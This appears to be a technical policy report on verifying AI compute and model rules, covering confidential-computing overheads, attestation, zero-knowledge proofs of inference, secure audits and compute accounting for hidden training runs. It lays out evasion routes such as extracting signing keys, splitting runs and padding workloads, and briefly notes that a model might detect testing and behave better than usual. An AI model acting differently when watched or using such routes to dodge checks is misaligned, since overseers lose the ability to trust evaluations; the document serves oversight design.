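| Study | Test | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Training on four GPUs, average of six models | 8.68 times as long per iteration |
| Lee and colleagues | Training GPT-2-XL on four GPUs, default settings | 41.6 times as long |
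| Lee and colleagues | Training GPT-2-XL on four GPUs, tuned settings | 3.03 times as long |
| Asad and Grunseid | Training a 41-billion-parameter dense model, 16-bit | 13% longer per step |
| Asad and Grunseid | Training a mixture-of-experts model of about 43 billion parameters | 11% longer |
| Asad and Grunseid | Training the dense model, 8-bit | 24% longer |
| Asad and Grunseid | Well-configured inference with a 229-billion-parameter model | 1.5% lower output on four GPUs, about 3% on eight |

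In both studies, most of the training overhead comes from communication between GPUs. The sending chip encrypts each message, and the receiving chip decrypts it and checks that nobody has altered it. With n GPUs in a ring, Lee and colleagues count 4 × (n − 1) of these cryptographic operations for each exchange of gradients. GPT-2-XL made 142 exchanges per iteration, so with four GPUs it needed

4 × 142 × (4 − 1) = 1,704 operations

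The model took up so much memory that each GPU could process only one text at a time, so there was little computation relative to the amount of encryption. Combining the gradients into fewer, larger messages cut the number of transfers from 145 to 9 and reduced the slowdown to 3.03 times.

The earlier figures come from encryption programs that Lee and colleagues wrote to imitate Nvidia's protection for several GPUs, because Nvidia had not yet released the necessary drivers. The imitation's running times were similar to those of one real H100. But a single GPU exchanges no gradients with others, so this comparison could not check the gradient exchange, which caused most of the slowdown.

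Asad and Grunseid used Blackwell's own encryption between GPUs, which slowed large transfers by roughly 10% to 18%. They also trained larger models with different software. The drop from 8.68 times to 13% therefore reflects changes in method and workload as well as better hardware.

Nvidia's protection can now cover more than one GPU. Hopper has a multi-GPU mode, Protected PCIe, which encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but, for speed, leaves the direct links between GPUs unencrypted. Blackwell can encrypt those links too. Google Cloud's attestation interface has separate fields for a single GPU, Protected PCIe and secure multi-GPU use. A regulator should ask which mode a developer used, because someone who intercepted the unencrypted links on Hopper could read or change the data passing between GPUs.

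The inference figures depend heavily on software. The processor sends instructions to the GPU through an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds to each. A program that bundles its instructions incurs this delay less often. Encryption can also force the GPU to wait while the processor collects each new token. On one GPU, confidential mode reduced the output of standard software by 34% to 39%, and that of corrected software by less than 1%.

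Two employees of Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing, wrote the later study, so an independent test would be valuable. They do publish unfavourable results, including the 24% for 8-bit training. Without protection, the 8-bit step took 14.5 seconds and the 16-bit step 13.95 seconds. These timings don't fit their explanation for the 24%, which is that 8-bit steps are shorter and so communication takes up more of each one.

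The 13% increase comes from a run that seems to have spent much of its time on communication. In one of their tests, encryption slowed a common type of exchange from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second. If this slowdown alone made the training step 13% longer, exchanges must have taken up about 70% of the step without encryption. A run that communicated less within each server would slow down less.

But a frontier run also depends on links between servers, which Asad and Grunseid did not measure. Confidential mode blocks GPUs from sending data directly to the network as they usually do, so the data must pass through the processors at both ends. The encrypted path between processor and GPU ran at about 10 gigabytes per second in one test and 3.5 in another, compared with 51.6 without protection. Lee and colleagues also expect encryption by the processor to be the main bottleneck when training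 uses several servers. The 13% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate for a run on 2,048 servers. Future hardware may avoid this bottleneck by letting GPUs and network cards exchange protected data directly.

Even within one server, an overhead of 10% to 13% is slightly more than MIRI considers acceptable. Petrie and Aarne make a rough guess that developers would tolerate an overhead of 1% to 2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy regulation and 20% with strong support from leadership.

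The hardware can also do more than it is currently used for. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Google sells confidential virtual machines, but neither its hosted model service nor Amazon's gives customers protected inference.

### When the prover owns the machine

SecurityWeek reported that researchers with physical access have extracted the keys that sign attestation reports. Intel and AMD exclude such access from their threat models, and Intel repeats this position in *TEE.fail* (2025).

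A cloud customer may reasonably accept this risk, because the cloud company guards its buildings, has a reputation to protect and usually gains little from opening a server to spy on one customer. A developer under a compute rule may own the building and servers, employ the guards and have months to tamper with the hardware undisturbed. It also has a direct motive, because a false report could let it avoid a legal duty or hide a treaty breach.

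Help Net Security notes that a valid signature cannot show whether it came from the authorised chip or from an attacker who had extracted the chip's key. In the second case, the regulator would still see the correct program, a fresh challenge and a total under the limit. As with billing records, the evidence is stronger if the developer rents its servers from an independent cloud company.

The damage from a stolen key also depends on how the meters report. If one meter collects all the counts and signs the total, a key stolen from its server is enough to falsify that total. If the regulator requires every server to send a signed count and a range proof that the count is not negative, one stolen key can hide only one server's work.

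Suppose the true total is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, spread evenly over the 2,048 servers. To report less than 10^25, the developer would have to falsify the counts from about 1,510 of them, even if each false count were zero. Inspectors who opened five servers at random would miss every falsified server only about 0.1% of the time. If falsifying one server's count were enough, they would miss that server more than 99% of the time. These percentages assume that tampering leaves marks the inspectors can recognise.

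### Inspections, seals and new hardware

One response to the ownership problem is to monitor the premises, although attestation would then depend partly on the kind of supervision it was meant to reduce. Cameras, access logs and guards from both sides could make it difficult to open a server unnoticed, as in MIRI's evaluation room. But the guards would have to cover thousands of servers, and maintenance staff would still need to replace faulty parts.

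Seals would reduce the need to watch every server constantly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that compute monitoring needs tamper-evident hardware, comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards, not unbreakable hardware. Petrie and Aarne agree for claims about past computation, where the aim is to ensure that tampering with many devices cannot go undetected. For promises about future use, they want an enclosure that permanently disables the chip if someone breaks in, because a developer could otherwise openly remove the controls and continue training. Such an enclosure must rarely give false alarms, since one could destroy an expensive chip, and it must also let heat escape and allow repairs.

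A more ambitious response is to build new hardware, such as the separate processor for counting FLOP described earlier. Petrie and Aarne would have it check the data going into and out of the AI chip, so its results would not depend on the chip's internals being trustworthy. Its designers would publish its plans for outsiders to examine. The processor could be built into the network card, which other companies might be able to do without the chipmaker. There it could monitor traffic between servers, which is useful for counting the FLOP in a large run.

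Building the checks into the main AI chip would make tampering harder but take longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years to add them to the leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stop being useful for frontier development. If manufacturers had started when their report appeared in April 2025, the changeover would have finished between about the start of 2029 and early 2033. Adding a device to existing servers would be quicker, but a developer might find the device easier to disconnect.

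### Trust in a few American manufacturers

Even with perfect seals, the regulator depends on the companies that issue the keys. According to Nvidia's *Architecture Overview*, Nvidia hosts the reference values and runs the cloud service that checks GPU reports against them. Nvidia's *Advanced Documentation* also lists local and customer-managed checking, but describes Nvidia's service as the most secure option. A regulator could run its own checks to avoid relying on Nvidia's results, but it would still need Nvidia's root certificate and published measurements.

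*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) says that the strength of attestation evidence depends partly on up-to-date reference values and trust in the hardware vendor. If a vendor approves faulty firmware, a chip that runs it will pass attestation. Anyone who misuses the vendor's certificate keys could certify a chip that does not exist. The vendor can also prevent an honest developer from proving compliance by revoking a real chip's certificate.

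Outsiders cannot easily check Nvidia's part of the system. Much of the firmware is secret, and Gu and colleagues had to infer what several components do by watching the messages between them. On the H100, they found 1,042 fields that still returned values in confidential mode, and asked Nvidia to explain their purpose. None of this is evidence of a back door, but a rival government would not accept a lack of evidence as assurance that there isn't one.

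Nvidia, Intel and AMD are all American companies, which a European regulator might accept for an ordinary compliance check. China would have much more reason to worry that the US government could order a manufacturer to approve false reports, insert a back door or revoke Chinese chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists sovereignty among the main threats to compute rules. It also warns that the concentration of chip manufacturing, which currently makes hardware controls practical, may not last long enough for those controls to be developed.

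Petrie and Aarne's open design addresses some of these concerns because each side could inspect it, and updates could require both sides' approval. Each side would still need evidence that the factory had built the published design. MIRI avoids this problem by not relying on a shared trusted chip.

Domestic regulators face the same problem when a developer designs its own AI chips, as Google does. If the developer also controls the root key, an attestation report ultimately depends on the developer's own signature. The regulator would need an outside body to hold the key and supervise the chips' manufacture.

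## Proving that the model tested is the model served

Some AI rules concern what a model does after training. Under the AI Act, the provider of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has to evaluate it, and the evaluation protects users only if the provider serves the same model. A provider could test one version and serve another that is cheaper to run. Neither users nor outside evaluators who access the model over the internet can reliably detect this from the replies, because a weaker model also writes convincing text.

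A provider can link the model it serves to the model that was tested by making a cryptographic commitment to the weights. The evaluator certifies that the model under that commitment passed the test, and anyone who later receives an answer can check that it came from the same weights without seeing the weights themselves. For both the test and the service, the evidence that the committed weights were used can be either a zero-knowledge proof or an attestation report from protected hardware.

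### Attaching a proof to an answer

In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) used zero-knowledge proofs to show that a model had produced particular outputs on a test dataset. Users could then check a claimed score without repeating the test or seeing the weights.

FlashProve, which Anthropic released on 2 November 2026, proves individual answers from a much larger model. Its Frontier Red Team built the system with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests uses ranging from consumer products to checks on rules about the pace of AI development. The system works like this:

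1. The provider commits to the weights and publishes a short fingerprint.
2. The model answers a question.
3. Afterwards, a separate program runs the committed model over the question and the finished reply together, and produces a proof.
4. Anyone with the fingerprint, the question and the reply can check the proof on an ordinary processor.

A language model writes one token at a time, because each choice depends on the tokens before it. Once the reply exists, though, a single pass over the whole text gives the model's scores at every position. If q is the question and t₁, t₂, … are the tokens of the reply, the proof shows that

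tⱼ = the highest-scoring next token after q, t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁

for each position j that the checker selected. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that the main benchmark checked only one generated token per request, but that checking every token of the reply made no measurable difference to the speed. A buyer should therefore insist on every token, since a proof about part of a reply does not cover the rest.

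Anthropic tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters. For each token, the prover handles only the roughly 17 billion active parameters, and it loads the weights in layer-sized segments. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), this lets it run on a single 80-gigabyte GPU with about 290 gigabytes of ordinary memory.

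### Speed, size and cost

With one H100, the prover handles about 110 tokens per second when it processes 24 requests at once. A single request runs at only 17.41 tokens per second, as Razzaq reported in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026), so a full 1,024-token request takes about a minute. A batch of 24 takes nearly four minutes, or a little over nine seconds per request. The user would normally read the answer and receive the proof later.

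Each proof is 18.78 megabytes, while the text of the request would fill only a few kilobytes. Checking a proof takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and 21 seconds on one, so an evaluator with many proofs should check them in parallel, one per thread, if the machine has enough memory. The initial commitment takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests, after which the provider has to commit again.

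Proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as reading prompts with vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load Anthropic tested. Writing a reply usually takes more GPU time per token than reading a prompt, so the multiple should be lower when proving is compared with writing replies. The arithmetic also differed, with vLLM using 8-bit floating point and the proof using 4-bit integer weights.

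Because proving an answer takes 70 to 95 times the GPU time, a provider is unlikely to prove every answer, but it could prove a random sample. Proving one answer in a thousand would add roughly 7% to 9% to the same baseline. If the provider substitutes another model for 1% of its answers, 300 random checks would catch at least one substitution about 95% of the time. Proving 300 full-length requests would take one H100 less than an hour.

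The provider must not know in advance which answers it will have to prove. An evaluator could pose as an ordinary customer, save the replies and ask for proofs later. This works because FlashProve creates its proofs after the model has answered. The evaluator would probably miss a substitution aimed at one customer, who would need proofs of the answers they received.

Proving a test score is also practical. For a benchmark of 10,000 questions that each fill the 1,024-token window, the proofs would take about 26 hours on one H100 and occupy nearly 190 gigabytes. Recursion could in principle combine them into a smaller proof.

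### Rival systems and unreviewed claims

Earlier proofs of inference were far slower. Polyhedra (2025) announced in March that its software could prove inference by an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in about 150 seconds per token. It used a single processor core, so hardware explains much of FlashProve's speed advantage. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the preprint behind the claim describes no experimental setup and has not been peer-reviewed.

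A fairer comparison is with VerInf, because Anthropic reports a result for the same 400-billion-parameter model. VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve would take about nine seconds in a full batch, or just under a minute for a single request. That would make it about 900 to 5,700 times faster, if Anthropic's figure for its competitor is right.

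Attestable, a company that announced $20 million of initial funding in August 2026, comes much closer to FlashProve's speed. It reports 53 to 77 tokens per second on a different model and claims a window of 16,000 tokens, about 16 times FlashProve's. But noze notes that Attestable calls these results "alpha". The company has not published its code, so its claim to have solved a problem that others considered impossible rests on its own measurements. Anthropic's figures are also self-reported, but outsiders with an H100 can check them by running the published code.

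*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a talk by Bing-Jyue Chen, a researcher at the University of Illinois, on how several groups have narrowed the gap between proving and running a model over the past two years. According to the workshop's summary, real-time proofs for frontier models are increasingly plausible in the coming years.

Much faster checks already exist for a verifier willing to accept weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* replaces the full proof with a Merkle tree of the model's calculations, from which the prover opens randomly sampled paths. This cut proving time from minutes to milliseconds in tests that included the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. However, the verifier sees the values the prover opens, and the sample may miss a small deviation.

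### Honest answers that fail

FlashProve proves an integer version of the model and requires that the model always choose the highest-scoring token. Commercial services normally use floating point and often pick among likely tokens at random. These differences are enough to make honest providers fail the check. When researchers used the integer model to score 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference, none of the replies matched its highest-scoring token at every position.

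If the two versions agree on 99% of tokens, a 500-token reply would match in full less than 1% of the time (0.99^500 ≈ 0.0066). A failed check is therefore no evidence of a substitution unless the provider claims to serve the integer model.

FlashProve also offers a looser rule, which accepts some tokens that aren't the model's top choice. The provider and the checker have to agree on how far a reply may deviate. If the limits are generous, a smaller model with similar training might pass, because its tokens would often be among the larger model's top choices. Ticong points out that a reply that passes this rule could have been produced by any means. It is cleaner to serve the integer model without random sampling, though users may like its answers less.

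The question and reply must together fit in a 1,024-token window, which is far smaller than a real conversation needs. The system also works only with mixture-of-experts models. It hides the weights but not the architecture, and Infobae reports Anthropic's warning that the time a proof takes could leak information about the weights. Delivering proofs on a fixed schedule would reduce this risk, as it would for proofs about compute.

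The fingerprint shows that two answers came from the same weights, but not which model those weights belong to. If a customer gets the fingerprint only from the service under suspicion, the service can commit to the cheaper model. A regulator could keep a public register that links each fingerprint to a model's name and test results. The register would need a new entry whenever the weights changed, even slightly. Anthropic's test, for example, used a version of Maverick that a third party had compressed to 4-bit weights. A certificate for Meta's original would not cover the compressed version, which may behave differently.

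### Checking the checker

Binance's faulty solvency program showed that a sound proof system can enforce the wrong rules. Anthropic tried to prevent this kind of mistake with Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Its team used Lean to prove FlashProve's completeness, soundness and zero-knowledge properties. The team also wrote a slow verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem.

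In practice, people would use a faster verifier written in C++, which agreed with the Lean version on every test proof but has no formal guarantee. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system. Someone still has to read the formal statements to check that they mean what users think. This check matters more because Claude, Anthropic's own model, helped to optimise the system.

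The program that produces proofs has not been formally verified either. A bug there should not make a sound verifier accept a false claim, since soundness holds against any prover. But it could break the zero-knowledge property, for example by reusing random numbers, and leak the provider's weights.

FlashProve's repository describes it as an unmaintained research artifact. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says there are no current plans to deploy FlashProve at Anthropic or any other laboratory.

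### A secret test on a secret model

The developer has to run the model on a question to prove how the model answers it, so the developer sees the question and could then train its next model on the test. An evaluator looking for dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a weapon, may also be unwilling to hand over the questions.

*Attestable Audits* (2025), which has no connection with the company Attestable, deals with this by putting the test and the weights into the same trusted execution environment. The procedure in outline is:

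1. The developer and the auditor agree on a testing program, which both can inspect.
2. The hardware loads the program and signs a report on it, which both sides check.
3. The developer sends the encrypted weights and the auditor sends the encrypted questions. Only the program can decrypt them.
4. The program runs the test and releases the score, with hashes that identify the weights, the questions and the program. A signature ties all of this to the hardware's report.

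The developer never sees the test questions, the auditor never sees the weights, and the public can check which models passed which tests. Users can also check that they are dealing with the audited model, because a server in protected hardware can attest to the hash of the weights it has loaded. The prototype ran typical audit benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1.

Asad and Grunseid's inference tests showed that the protection adds little overhead on recent hardware. Protected hardware can also run the model's usual arithmetic, so the score should be the same as in an unprotected test. If the protected area has too little memory and the developer has to compress the model, the score may differ, and the certificate covers only the compressed version.

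The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has piloted this kind of secure evaluation with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. The institute needs to protect its test questions, and Anthropic needs to protect its model weights. Everyone in a pilot wants the system to work, but a developer facing a compulsory audit could have a reason to cheat and months to prepare.

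The difficulty is again who owns the machine. If the developer owns it, the developer might extract the auditor's questions, or steal the signing key and forge a pass. If the auditor owns it, the weights are at risk. Leaking the weights would be worse than leaking the questions, which the auditor can replace. Having a neutral cloud company own the machine is a reasonable compromise. An audit also needs only a few machines for a short time, so guards from both sides could watch them.

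Serving is harder to protect because it continues for months on servers that the provider may own. An attacker who stole one signing key could use it to vouch for many servers running a different model. A zero-knowledge proof involves no such key, and each proof applies only to its own answer.

### Questions chosen after the commitment

A test score is only one thing an auditor might want to know about a model. ZkAudit, the 2024 system mentioned earlier, allows many others. Once the developer has committed to the training data D and the weights W and proved the training, the auditor names a function F and the developer releases

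y = F(D, W)

with a zero-knowledge proof that y is correct. The function might report the model's score on new questions, or whether a particular photograph was in the training data. The ZkAudit researchers demonstrated audits for copyright and censorship, among others.

The work on ZkAudit used image classifiers and simple recommendation systems. The main obstacle to using ZkAudit for a large language model is the proof of training. An audit that computes a function of the weights alone, such as a test score, does not need that proof. But without the proof, nothing ties the committed data to the model, so the developer could commit to a harmless dataset that it never used.

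Answering questions about the data can also take a lot of computation, because a function that reads every document has to process trillions of tokens. Checking for an exact copy of a document can take much less. The developer sorts the documents' hashes before building the Merkle tree and proves that they are in order. It can then show that a document is absent by proving that two neighbouring hashes lie on either side of where that document's hash would be. Changing one character of the document would defeat this check.

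ZkAudit's privacy depends on the audit function F. If F returned the model's first million weights, the proof would be valid, but the output would reveal part of the model. The developer therefore needs to see each function before answering, and the rules need to specify which functions it may refuse.

### Cost, trust and leakage

| | Proof of inference (FlashProve) | Protected hardware |
|---|---|---|
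| Extra GPU time | About 70–95 times prompt processing | About 1.5–3% in the best recent tests |
| Arithmetic | Integer version of the model | The model's usual arithmetic |
| What the checker trusts | The verifier program and its cryptography | The chipmaker, its keys, the approved program and the building's security |
| Who sees the test questions | The developer and the checker | Only the auditor, if the hardware holds |
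| What leaks in normal use | The architecture, and possibly hints from timing | The released result, and possibly hints from timing |
| If the protection fails | A false answer could pass, or weights could leak | A false answer could pass, and weights or questions could leak |

Both routes also depend on a trusted source for the model's fingerprint or hash.

For a confidential safety test, protected hardware is the better choice today because, unlike a zero-knowledge proof, it hides the questions from the developer. For checking answers from a provider's own servers, the proof has an advantage because it works even if the provider controls the building. A regulator could combine them by running the test in protected hardware and requiring zero-knowledge proofs for a small sample of answers. The test and the proofs would have to cover the same weights in the same number format. This combination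 is still some way off, because the provider would currently also have to serve an integer model and keep conversations very short.

### What a private pass mark hides

A model may receive a "passed" certificate even if the test was poor. If the questions are secret, outsiders cannot see whether they were too easy or left out the most serious dangers. Publishing the current questions would let developers train on them, but independent experts could review them in confidence, and the auditor could publish old questions after replacing them.

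A model may also pass by luck. Suppose it must refuse at least 90 of 100 dangerous requests to pass. A model that refuses 85% of such requests in general has about a 10% chance of passing. If the developer submits ten such models, each tested on new questions, the chance that at least one passes is about 65%. The developer could then publish that model's certificate without disclosing the other nine attempts. Auditors should therefore publish the total number of attempts, including failures.

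Selective reporting could also affect one suggested use of FlashProve, which is to prove that an advanced model checked a software library for vulnerabilities. A developer could reword the request until the model reported no problems, then attach a valid proof to that reply.

Training for the test is harder to rule out. A developer that commits to the weights before seeing the questions can't adjust them afterwards, but it may already have trained on similar questions. If the auditor reveals exact scores, a developer that submits many versions can use those scores to gradually fit a model to a test it has never seen. A pass-or-fail result reveals less. A model might also detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Every proof would still be correct, because the tested and served weights would be the same.

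Finally, users rarely use a model on its own. The provider adds instructions, filters that block some requests, and tools for searching the web or running code. A model that refuses dangerous requests with a filter in place may answer them without it, and one that failed at a dangerous task in the test may succeed once it can run code.

The certificate could cover more of this system. A checker using FlashProve needs the model's whole input, so the provider would have to disclose any instructions it added, and these would take up some of the 1,024 tokens. Protected hardware is more flexible because the approved program can include the filters and keep the instructions secret. But neither method can fix in advance which web pages a model will read. If the model calls tools and acts on the results over a long task, an evaluator would have to test it with those tools on tasks of that length,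 and the certificate would have to list the tools as well as the weights.

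## Proving that no undeclared run took place

A developer could give valid proofs that it trained, tested and served one model exactly as declared, and secretly train a second model on other chips. It could also divide a large run into parts, declare each part as a separate small model, and give valid proofs for each.

The main proposal for closing this gap is compute accounting. An undeclared run doesn't appear in the developer's records, but it still uses chips, and their use can be checked. The operator of a data centre lists its chips, measures how many hours they ran and shows what they did in those hours. If the unexplained hours are too few for a run above the threshold, no such run took place on those chips.

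*Verifying International Agreements on AI* distinguishes undeclared work on known clusters from work on undeclared clusters. Compute accounting covers only the first. A cheating developer will choose whichever route the verifier checks less well, so a perfect account of the known chips is worth little if other chips are easy to hide.

### How large a gap a hidden run needs

An H100 running at 40% utilisation performs about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second. A run at the European threshold therefore needs

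10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 6.9 million chip-hours

A cluster of 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. The hidden run would take up 3.2% of them, which is like having 3,200 of the chips work on it for the whole period. The operator has to explain the other 96.8%. Suppose it presents this account:

| Use | Chip-hours | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One declared training run | 96 million | Re-runs or proofs of sampled steps |
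| Answering users' questions | 84 million | Re-runs of sampled answers |
| Customers' smaller jobs | 21 million | Signed usage records |
| Idle or switched off | 10 million | Electricity meters |
| Unexplained | 5 million | None |

Five million chip-hours amount to 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation, so the account passes, but at 60% they amount to 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP and it fails. The verifier can't observe how efficiently a hidden run used its chips, so it has to assume the highest utilisation that a cheating developer could plausibly reach.

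| Chips and period | Useful FLOP per second per chip | Share that could hide 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One site of 100,000 chips, 90 days | 4 × 10^14 | 3.2% |
| The same site | 6 × 10^14 | 2.1% |
| The same site, at theoretical peak | 10^15 | 1.3% |
| Ten such sites, 90 days | 4 × 10^14 | 0.32% |
| Ten such sites, 90 days | 6 × 10^14 | 0.21% |
| Ten such sites, one year | 6 × 10^14 | 0.05% |

A run takes up a smaller share of the owner's total compute when the owner has more sites, because the run stays the same size while the total grows. If a regulator allowed each of ten sites an unexplained remainder of 3.2%, their owner could hide ten runs, or one run of 10^26 FLOP split across the sites. The allowance therefore has to apply to the owner's total. It also has to apply cumulatively across reporting periods, since a run spread over a year needs only 0.8% of a single site's compute each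 quarter.

A rule set at 10^26 FLOP, like California's, would allow ten times as much compute as one set at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The difference matters because *Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers runs that use thousands of chips for several months, and suggests that a cut-off in the hundreds of thousands of chips may be more practical. A run at the European threshold is near the bottom of the range the method was meant to detect.

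### What counts as an explanation

A developer might claim more hours for a declared job than the job needed. The verifier can work out the job's operations from the model and data, but has to estimate how quickly the chips performed them. Suppose the verifier assumes 40% utilisation and the developer actually reached 45%. The job then took only 89% of the hours the verifier allowed for it, leaving 11% free for a hidden run. If the verifier instead assumes 45% and an honest developer reached only 40%, 11% of the hours the developer spent on the job look suspicious.

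To keep this error below 3.2% across the whole cluster, the verifier would have to know the utilisation to within about 1.3 percentage points. That would be difficult. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that utilisation varies from under 1% to around 90% depending on the workload, hardware and software. Even in Meta's Llama 3 training, throughput changed by 1% to 2% with the time of day.

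Another method estimates the operations from electricity use. This requires knowing how many operations the chips perform per unit of energy, which depends on factors such as number format, memory traffic and temperature. The estimate would also include operations that chips repeat to save memory. In the earlier example, these raised a run from 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so an honest developer that declared the lower figure would seem to be hiding a third of its work.

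The verifier could instead compare each chip's pattern of power use over time with the pattern the declared job should produce, which avoids converting energy into operations. But a developer might be able to finish a job in fewer hours while keeping its pattern, and nobody has shown how hard this would be.

A developer could also pad its declared work. It could claim to have answered the same question a thousand times when it computed the answer once and stored it, or submit a program full of useless operations and skip them when running it. Checks for duplicates would catch the stored answers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls skipped operations the harder case and suggests using a compiler and an AI model to search the code for them. Scientific work such as weather simulation would need its own checks, unless the operator moved it to other kinds of chip.

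Automatic classifiers can label jobs using fewer resources. In tests cited by *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, they recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power and network use. If 5% of the example cluster's chip-hours were mislabelled, that would be 10.8 million chip-hours, more than a hidden run needs. The tests also didn't include operators trying to disguise their work.

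### An account that hides the customers

A cloud company may not want to tell a regulator, or a foreign government, how much each customer used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* would protect such information by analysing it in protected hardware or a guarded cluster. For the addition itself, the commitments from the three-workload example are enough:

1. For each job, a trusted meter signs a Pedersen commitment to the number of chip-hours and attaches a code that stands for the customer.
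2. By the same method as in that example, the operator proves that no committed number is negative and that the remainder, which is 216 million minus the committed total, lies between 0 and the permitted maximum.
3. The regulator multiplies the commitments that share a customer code. The operator proves that each customer's total is also below the maximum, or links it to a declared run.

In the example, the regulator learns that the remainder is small enough, but not that it is 5 million chip-hours, and it doesn't learn any customer's name or total. It sees how many jobs each code has, unless the operator pads the list with zeros. If the site has several kinds of chip, the entries should be in FLOP at peak speed, because an operator can hide more work in an hour on a fast chip.

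Step 3 is needed because a developer could split a large run into smaller jobs. Customers' smaller jobs total 21 million chip-hours, which would be enough for three runs at the threshold if they all belonged to one developer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a calculation that training BLOOM, a language model that took about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, could have been disguised as 58 runs of 10^22 FLOP each. It also describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for cloud companies to add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of the threshold, without looking at data or code.

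A developer could respond by using several cloud companies. If every company had to use the same code for the same customer, the regulator could multiply the commitments across companies too. The developer could still prevent all its usage from being added together by using shell companies with separate codes, so someone has to check who owns each customer, which cryptography can't do.

A run could also combine 5 million unexplained chip-hours with 3 million from a small customer's account, each below its own limit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes adding a buffer to prevent this, such as halving the limits. The limit on unexplained chip-hours would then be about 3.5 million, and the customer's account in this example would also exceed its limit.

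### Where the measurements could come from

The result of the arithmetic is only as accurate as the signed numbers. As with attestation generally, an owner who extracts a meter's key can sign false numbers.

**On-chip meters** would record the work each chip does. In one design in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, chips sign a certificate for each job stating its chip-hours. A developer who deleted a certificate would be unable to account for those chip-hours. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes another design, which spreads 10,000 small security circuits across a chip, each with its own usage allowance. The circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100, but they may be too small to include protection against attackers who work out their secrets by measuring their power use.

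**A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG)** is the tamper-resistant, FLOP-counting processor described earlier, with rules that the parties could update. It could compare snapshots of the chip's memory with the declared job and control which other chips the chip communicates with. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests encrypting the links between chips so that a verifier can confirm which ones formed a cluster. This would help detect a large run split into smaller ones, because ten "separate" runs on chips that were constantly exchanging data would look like one large run.

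**Restricted links** between groups of chips would reduce the number of hours that need explaining. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other but a link to the outside that can carry text and is too slow for training updates. At 40% utilisation, 128 H100s would need over six years to perform 10^25 FLOP. The verifier could exclude such a group without seeing any code, as long as it could check that nobody had added a cable.

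The bandwidth limit has to be tight. If a group's link can carry only the text it generates, at 100,000 tokens a second and four bytes per token, then sending one full set of updates for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, about 810 gigabytes, would take 23 days. A proposal in a US government request for comment would have allowed 1 gigabyte per second, which would carry the same updates in under 14 minutes. Developers have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, and one such run exchanged updates only every 38 minutes. Restricted groups could also generate practice answers for a model that learns from its own attempts, because text needs little bandwidth. The slow delivery of new weights would hinder this but might not prevent it.

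A chip registry would supply the total from which everything else is subtracted. It would record each chip's owner and location from the factory to its destruction. O'Gara and colleagues note that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a registry could exclude nearly all other electronics. Chips could help confirm their location by answering a signed challenge from a nearby server. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is at most 300 kilometres away, provided nobody has copied its key.

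Inspection needs no new technology. Inspectors can count chips, install cameras and visit a building during construction to look for hidden rooms, but they can't tell by looking at a chip what it calculated last month.

### How ready the mechanisms are

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means that working systems or prototypes exist, and "near-term" means that the mechanism still needs engineering but not fundamental research. "Requires R&D" means that no working prototype exists, and "speculative" means that there is no clear way to build the mechanism.

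| Source of evidence | Rating, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Currently deployable |
| Electricity monitoring | Currently deployable for rough detection, near-term for identifying AI training |
| Workload classifiers | Currently deployable with cooperative operators, near-term against evasion |
| Physical inspection | Currently deployable |
| Chip registry | Near-term |
| Location checks by software | Near-term |
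| Restricted links | Near-term outside the chip, speculative inside it |
| On-chip meters | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG | Requires R&D |

The mechanisms available now can find and count chips, but the ones that could show precisely what the chips did are years away. For on-chip mechanisms, the taxonomy cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years of development, and another 4 years before enough chips have them. By that estimate, if chipmakers had started in April 2026, enough chips would have the mechanisms between late 2031 and spring 2034.

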